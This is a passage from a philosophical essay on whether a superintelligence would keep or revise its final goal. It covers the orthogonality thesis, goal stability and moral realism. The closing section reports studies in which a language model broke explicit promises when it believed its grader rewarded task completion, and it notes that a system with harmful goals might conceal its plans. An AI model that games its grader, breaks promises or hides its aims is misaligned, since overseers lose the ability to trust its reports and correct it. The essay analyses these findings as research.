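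One of the supposedly inaccessible thoughts is that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. Häggström argues that for a machine that cares only about Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins. If killing everyone leaves the number of wins unchanged, the killing has zero utility, and the machine rejects the thought because it is intelligent enough to see that the thought is false.

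This reading of "utility" favours Häggström, but Müller and Cannon meant something else. When critics questioned a similar item on the list, Müller and Cannon explained that they were using the word as Jeremy Bentham did, to mean pleasure and the absence of pain. Häggström considers that reading too. The machine could then accept that killing everyone would reduce the world's balance of pleasure over suffering, and still not care. The thought would not stop the machine on either reading, unless there are moral truths that motivate anyone who understands them.

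In the same exchange, Müller and Cannon said they interpret the orthogonality thesis to mean that an agent cannot even consider whether a world with more pleasure is better than one with more pain. But Bostrom's thesis puts no limit on what an agent can consider, so the list does not show that defenders of the thesis have arbitrarily restricted what the machine can think about.

Häggström has a more speculative explanation of why humans change their goals so readily. He suggests that we don't know clearly what we want, so we try out different goals and other people can easily influence us. A superintelligence that knew its goal would be more steadfast, and he says the nearest human equivalent may be a drug addict who robs his own mother to buy heroin. But the example seems to count partly against him, since many addicts know exactly what they crave and wish they didn't crave it.

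### Ability and motive

Dung accepts that a superintelligence would probably be able to reconsider its goal, and that it might write better ethics papers than any human. But he argues that having an ability doesn't give an agent a motive to use it, and that, by the goal-stability argument, a machine whose only goal is paperclips will seldom have a motive to change that goal.

*Orthogonality*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates this with tiny titanium cubes. Someone who had to sell such cubes to feed their family wouldn't stop making them after realising that cubes are boring. A mind that makes cubes for their own sake could have the same skills as this person. It could get top marks in an ethics exam, but its answers wouldn't affect what it did, because it chooses its actions by how many cubes they will produce.

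Language models can already explain what is wrong with a crude reading of a goal. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reports asking a model whether, as a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. The model said no, and explained that the aim would be to save lives and end suffering. This is good evidence that a superintelligence would understand what people mean by such a goal, but weaker evidence about what it would do, because a system with harmful goals would have a reason to give the same answer. The paper acknowledges that a system seeking to disempower humanity would gain little by announcing its plans.

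Dung still has to explain why humans revise their final goals and a superintelligence wouldn't. The first of his two answers is that our final goals may be basic biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. On this view, someone who gives up counting sand has changed only an instrumental goal. But people on hunger strike refuse food for causes they care about more, and it is hard to believe that everything we value is a means to satisfying a few biological drives. The answer also risks making it true by definition that final goals are stable, as Häggström's reply to Lindenfors does.

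Dung's second answer is that humans and machines may differ. Engineers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a reward that they specify. The same method can work with very different rewards. Some systems trained on video games have learned to circle around collecting points instead of playing as their designers intended. Dung takes this as some evidence that a machine's final goal can be independent of its intelligence, even if a human's is not. He leaves open whether engineers could train a system to handle a wide range of complex tasks with any reward they chose.

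*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the separation of intelligence from values, arguing that evolved intelligence is inherently value-laden because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This fits Dung's suggestion that humans may be a special case. The argument would count against him if machines could become generally intelligent only by a similar process. Even then, the resulting values might concern the machine's own survival more than anyone else's welfare.

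### Would dropping the goal be irrational?

Häggström and Dung both rely on the goal-stability argument, which Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They argue that an agent doesn't violate instrumental rationality by abandoning its goal, because instrumental rationality only requires an agent to take the means to goals it still has.

In an online debate about *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a critic adapts one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and never finish. On Southan and his co-authors' view, she can ignore the button without being irrational on either day, because on the first day she works on the wall and on the second she no longer wants it blue. The critic replies that she is irrational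 when she decides not to press the button, because at that point she still wants the wall blue and knows she must press the button to finish it.

The critic's reply seems right for an agent that scores whole futures by its present utility function, since a future with an unfinished wall scores lower. Southan uses "goal" more loosely, to mean an end that the agent intends to bring about, and an agent might have such a goal without caring what happens after the goal is lost. He also accepts that keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it, and says the article doesn't predict what an agent would do. So the timing problem shows at most that a rational agent could drop its goal, and gives it no reason to do so.

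In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to examine agents with randomly selected desires. He found that instrumental rationality biases even these agents towards choices that preserve their desires. This bias supports the claim that an intelligent agent would probably keep its goal, but does not guarantee that it would.

### Two ways to repair the argument

Müller and Cannon anticipated the reply that a superintelligence might see what is right and not care. This is one of two extra assumptions they consider that might repair the argument for existential risk. They object that it needs its own defence, since it is unclear whether moral insight is possible without moral motivation. They also ask whether a superintelligence without any motivation could exist, and whether it would be dangerous.

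But a machine can lack moral motivation and still be strongly motivated to make paperclips. Müller and Cannon add that anyone who makes this assumption no longer needs the orthogonality thesis. I think they get the relation between the assumption and the thesis wrong, because a highly intelligent agent unmoved by morality is the kind of agent that is possible under the thesis.

The other repair is to assume relativism, the view that any goal is as good as any other, so that reflection could never show one to be better. Müller and Cannon complain that those who warn of existential risk haven't stated or defended this assumption. They add that a relativist could call human extinction bad only by her own ethics, and couldn't discuss the matter with someone who disagreed. Häggström calls this a straw man. He is highly sceptical of moral realism, yet says he argues about ethics almost daily.

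The argument doesn't need relativism. Yudkowsky explains that a paperclip maximiser calculates which action leads to the most paperclips, without judging whether paperclips are worth having, so it isn't disagreeing with us about what is good. Even if kindness really were better than making paperclips, the machine would make the same choices.

### Does the charge of equivocation survive?

If "general" means only "across all domains", I think instrumental intelligence is enough for the first premise. A machine that had it in every domain could plan, persuade people, do research and work out how people would try to stop it. The second premise can use the same sense of "intelligence". Müller and Cannon themselves quote the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who combine instrumental ability with generality by defining intelligence as the ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

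A superintelligence would surpass us in ethics, as in other domains, so it would be very good at working out what is right by any standard we gave it. The charge of equivocation holds only if general intelligence also includes a tendency to replace a final goal that fares badly on reflection. We could define intelligence that way, but a paperclip maximiser that failed to meet the definition would be just as powerful. Yudkowsky points out that if a machine can build a Dyson sphere, a vast structure that captures a star's energy, it makes no practical difference whether we call it intelligent.

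Müller and Cannon could instead argue that, in practice, broad intelligence comes with this tendency. In reply to critics, they said that purely instrumental intelligence would be very limited, and that a machine general enough to threaten humanity would be too general for the orthogonality thesis to hold. Yudkowsky accepts that discovering such a link would refute his strong form of the thesis. For example, the strong form would be false if a paperclip maximiser could avoid seeing its goal as pointless only because of a defect that also limited its intelligence. Müller and Cannon's evidence for the link comes from humans, who may have had many competing goals to begin with.

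Müller and Cannon also don't say what standard a machine would use to judge its final goal. A critic suggested that people who seem to give up a final goal are really judging it by a deeper one. They replied that an agent might need some fixed goal to judge anything at all, and that they had no theory of this.

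## Would an agent drop a goal that it saw no reason to pursue?

Müller and Cannon had no theory of how a machine would judge its final goal. In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) argues that it would judge the goal by the values it came to recognise as it learned about the world.

Engineers call a self-driving car autonomous because it steers itself, although someone else decided that it should drive. Kant used the word for the capacity to give oneself the law, and Totschnig calls this full autonomy. In a 2019 paper, he first sketched his case that a machine could have full autonomy. He aimed only to make the opposing view seem implausible then, but by 2020 he thought he had refuted it.

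The opposing view rests on the goal-stability argument, which Totschnig calls the finality argument. In a second version he gives, only a higher-ranking goal could justify changing a goal, and nothing ranks above a final goal. He grants that defenders can answer two obvious objections. To the objection that people do change the direction of their lives, they can reply that this is perhaps only because evolution left people with competing drives. To the objection that turning the universe into office supplies seems mad, they can reply that a machine might not share our sense of what is mad. He himself objects that the argument wrongly treats what an agent wants as entirely separate from what it believes about the world.

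### When the terms of a goal stop making sense

Petersen made an exception for a machine whose goal specified paperclips exactly, by alloy, shape and size. Totschnig thinks the exception is unnecessary, because even technical terms depend on theories. Since 1983, scientists have defined the metre as the distance light travels through a vacuum in 1/299,792,458 of a second. To understand this definition, a machine must understand "light", "vacuum" and "second", which scientists define in further terms. If the theories behind these terms turned out to be wrong or confused, the machine would have to reinterpret its goal or abandon it as meaningless.

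Totschnig asks what we would do with a goal phrased in terms of aether, the invisible medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light. Suppose an engineer of that time had built a machine to make the aether vibrate as much as possible, and the machine then learned that there is no aether. If the machine interpreted the goal as the engineer did, it could never achieve it. If it interpreted the goal as the engineer would have with a knowledge of modern physics, it might build lamps. Totschnig compares the choice between these interpretations to the long debate over how to interpret a political constitution.

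The goal-stability argument doesn't settle which reading the machine would choose. Its utility function U gives scores to states of the aether. To use U in a world without aether, the machine needs a translation *t* that matches each state *s* in the new physics to a state in the old one. It can then score *s* as

U′(s) = U(t(s))

Different translations produce different goals, and the machine can't use U to choose between them, because U gives no score to a state in the new physics until the machine has chosen a translation. This is a gap in the argument that an agent will always judge a change of goal by its present goal.

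But even a machine that kept the literal reading might not drop its goal. Suppose it is 99% sure that there is no aether, and scores every outcome as 0 if there is none. The expected utility of an act is then

EU(a) = 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × U(a, if there is aether)

Multiplying all the scores by 0.01 doesn't change their order, so the machine would act just as it did when it was sure the aether existed. If it became completely certain that there was none, it would be indifferent between all its options, including adopting a new goal.

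The history of the metre suggests that goals may survive changes in theory better than Totschnig expects. Scientists chose the 1983 definition to match the previous one, so a paperclip that was three centimetres long in 1982 was still three centimetres long in 1984. Totschnig could reply that a superintelligence might develop a far stranger picture of the world than any human has. He admits that his estimate of how far a goal would shift is speculative.

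Bostrom also thinks a machine might discover that its ways of thinking about value were confused. He hopes it could keep essentially the same goal and understand it better. Totschnig replies that even if the goal's wording stayed the same, we couldn't predict what the machine would take it to mean, so for practical purposes it would be choosing its own goal. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to control a superintelligence by wording its goal carefully, but less of one for the orthogonality thesis, because a machine could reinterpret a bad goal many times without arriving at a good one.

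### Does a goal need a ground?

Totschnig considers his second argument incontrovertible. He argues that a general intelligence would understand what goals are and what its own goal meant. He thinks it would know that a goal gets its force from a value or principle that it serves, and that a goal that serves none is "irrelevant and moot". He concludes that it would adopt only goals that it found valid. This conclusion is much stronger than the one he set out to prove, that a machine could change its final goal.

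The goal the machine would adopt depends on where values come from. Totschnig names four accounts of their origin and expects a general AI to change its original goal under any of them. The last column of the table lists ways a paperclip maximiser might keep its goal under each account.

| Account | Source of value | How the machine might keep its goal |
|---|---|---|
| Objectivist | The objective world | It learns what is valuable and doesn't care |
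| Kantian | The agent's own reason | Its plans are coherent, like those of Gibbard's Caligula |
| Evolutionary | The agent's evolution | The process that formed it favoured making paperclips |
| Subjectivist | The agent's own will | It wants paperclips |

The subjectivist account seems especially unhelpful to Totschnig. If an agent's will is the source of value, then an agent that wants paperclips needs no further reason to pursue them. A machine that understood this might realise that it was free to want something else, but that wouldn't give it a reason to.

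Requiring every goal to have a ground also raises a problem. If the value behind a goal needs its own ground, the search for grounds never ends. If it doesn't, an agent can value at least one thing without a further ground, and Totschnig would have to explain why that thing couldn't be paperclips. His requirement works well for instrumental goals. For example, someone who campaigns for a dam to prevent floods should stop on learning that the dam would cause them. But a final goal is by definition something an agent wants for its own sake.

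Suppose the machine nevertheless concludes that paperclips have no value. This doesn't change how many paperclips it expects from keeping its goal or from switching, because its utility function counts paperclips whether or not they are valuable. A machine designed to make whatever is valuable would lose interest in paperclips as it came to doubt their value, but paperclips were never its final goal.

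Human cases support both answers. Some people who lose their religious faith give up the life they built around it. But many philosophers who think nothing is valuable independently of what people want still love their children and keep their promises. Totschnig argues that people sometimes reorient their lives because their view of where value comes from has changed, and not just because their minds are disorganized. If he is right, an intelligent agent could drop a goal for this reason. It doesn't follow that every intelligent agent must, and an agent that saw no reason to pursue any goal would have no more reason to stop than to continue.

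### Accidents and imposed values

A machine might also lose its goal by mistake. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (Dennis, 2020), a computer scientist's commentary on Totschnig's article, points out that no agent can have a perfect model of the world, because the model would have to be as complex as the world. So even an agent that avoided every act it expected to change its utility function might choose one that did. Real systems also have limited time and memory, so they may settle for an act that is good enough or prefer a safe act to a risky one with higher expected utility. Dennis thinks such systems might sometimes change their utility functions deliberately.

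Even rare mistakes could matter over a long enough time. Suppose a machine rewrites itself 1,000 times, and each rewrite has an independent 0.1% chance of changing its goal. The chance that its original goal survives is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

so it will probably lose the goal. But the machine could make the same calculation, and would have good reason to check each new version against a backup. A more intelligent machine should be better at this. There is also no reason to expect a random error to improve the goal, and the machine would then protect its new goal as carefully as it had protected the old one.

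Dennis is less sure than Totschnig that a fully autonomous agent must be able to change its final goal. She imagines a machine with two utility functions, one for serving humanity and a lower-ranked one for making paperclips. When the world has enough paperclips, the machine switches to making something more useful. She expects Totschnig to deny that this machine is fully autonomous, because its highest goal never changes. But many people would call it autonomous, and she doesn't think philosophers have settled what the word means.

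Totschnig concludes that fears of a paperclip AI are unfounded, but so are hopes of controlling an AI as capable as humans or more so. Dennis questions the second conclusion. She objects that Totschnig considers only how a machine might acquire values for itself, when designers might be able to impose them. She cites an "ethical governor," designed by the roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues, that can veto an autonomous weapon's attack if it would break the laws of war. If designers could specify human values accurately and make them permanent, a fully autonomous machine might also be friendly.

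The good news is even less secure, because if a machine's goal can change through error or reinterpretation, it could start out harmless and become as destructive as maximising paperclips. Totschnig needs his argument about validity to rule this out.

### The Moral Realism Tall Order

On the objectivist account, a superintelligence might discover that making paperclips is wrong. Häggström identifies three conditions under which we could expect this discovery to change its behaviour:

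- There are objective moral truths.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them will act on them.

He calls the combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. The third condition is essential because, without it, a machine that cared only about winning at Go could know the moral truths and ignore them.

If all three conditions hold, the goal-stability argument fails, because something other than an agent's present goal can motivate it. Häggström concedes that this would defeat most of his case against Müller and Cannon. It would also undermine his admittedly circular reply to Lindenfors, because stable final goals like making paperclips might then be impossible.

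Häggström doubts the Tall Order but doesn't think anyone should give it a probability of zero. If it had a 20% chance of being true, and its truth would remove all the danger, an existential risk of 10% would fall to 8%. But even a perfectly moral superintelligence might not be safe for us. Häggström cites Bostrom's discussion of the possibility that morality requires maximising pleasure. A machine that acted on this might convert all available matter, including people, into whatever arrangement produced the most pleasure per kilogram.

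Häggström, following a suggestion from Armstrong, pictures a machine's final goal as a point moving through the space of possible goals. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the point could stop almost anywhere. If the Tall Order is true, it would end at the goal morality prescribes, wherever it started. There might also be several possible end points, or the point might never settle.

For example, let *w* be the share of a machine's concern that goes to human welfare, with the rest going to paperclips. If reflection never changes *w*, the machine keeps whatever value of *w* it started with. If each round of reflection moves *w* halfway to 1, a machine that starts at 0.2 will move to 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, and eventually care almost entirely about welfare. But reflection might instead strengthen whichever concern is already larger. A machine would then end up caring only about paperclips if it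 started below 0.5, and only about welfare if it started above.

In the last case, almost every machine revises its goal, but the goal it ends up with still depends on the one it started with. Evidence that intelligent agents tend to revise their goals therefore wouldn't show that they tend towards the same goal. Häggström suggests that designers would mainly need to find out which end points are good and give the machine a starting goal that would move towards one of them.

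### Would moral judgments motivate a machine?

Moral internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right is thereby motivated, or has a reason, to do it. Dung argues that even a strong version that allows no exceptions does not supply Häggström's third condition.

An amoralist is someone who understands morality well but doesn't care about it, such as a professor of moral philosophy who gives excellent advice and feels no inclination to follow it. Psychopaths may be real examples. Strong internalists accept that there could be such people, but deny that amoralists make sincere moral judgments. On one account, when an amoralist says that she ought to help, she means only that helping is what other people call right.

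Suppose a superintelligence says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. Strong internalism implies that it didn't sincerely judge killing to be wrong, but doesn't imply that it would have spared anyone, which Dung calls "not comforting."

Dung argues that a machine incapable of sincere moral judgments could still be a superintelligence. One might object that it would lack something that humans have, but Dung replies that an amoralist lacks the right motivation, which is independent of intelligence.

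Many internalists hold the weaker view that moral judgments motivate only people who meet some condition, such as being psychologically normal or practically rational. Many also think that other motives can outweigh moral ones. A superintelligence might not meet the condition, or it might want paperclips more than it wants to do right.

Dung's reply doesn't refute the Tall Order, because Häggström's third condition is about what agents do, not which judgments count as sincere. Knowledge of moral truths might cause any sufficiently intelligent agent to act on them, but this is a substantial claim about how minds work, and it needs more support than a definition of moral judgment.

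Dung reports that in the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, 65.35% of metaethicists, who study the nature of morality, accepted or leaned towards moral realism. 41.18% favoured internalism, the view that moral judgments necessarily motivate, and 44.80% favoured externalism, which denies this. If the answers were independent, about 27% would favour both realism and internalism (0.6535 × 0.4118 ≈ 0.27). Dung thinks realists are more likely to be externalists, so the true share is probably lower. Even those who favour both needn't accept that every intelligent agent would act on the moral truths it knew.

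### Evidence from AI systems

Intelligence and good motives might still tend to develop together. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethical considerations may have a common basis, so that an AI couldn't easily lose one ability without damaging the other. He cites research finding that psychopaths control their impulses poorly and fail to foresee bad outcomes, even for themselves. Dung's evidence weighs against this view, since engineers can train systems to pursue almost any reward, at least on narrow tasks.

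In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues studied versions of OpenAI's language model o3 from a training run without safety training. They gave copies of each version opposite beliefs about whether its grader, the program that scores its answers, rewarded honesty or finishing the task. They also told each copy that OpenAI's leaders wanted the reverse. A late version broke an explicit promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. More training apparently made the model more responsive to what it believed the grader rewarded, without making it reliably honest. The paper also cites a 2025 finding by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues that rewarding models for unintended behaviour can make them misbehave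 more widely. Moral and general learning may therefore be linked in harmful ways too.

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six language models repeatedly rewrite their own standing instructions. Honesty, clarity and curiosity recurred across all six, and persisted through more than 100 revisions in one run. This is some evidence of stability, but Stroganov measured what the models wrote, not how they behaved. Højmark and colleagues measured behaviour, mostly on short coding tasks, but their method can't distinguish a model that pursues the grader's approval for its own sake from one that pursues it as a means to something else.
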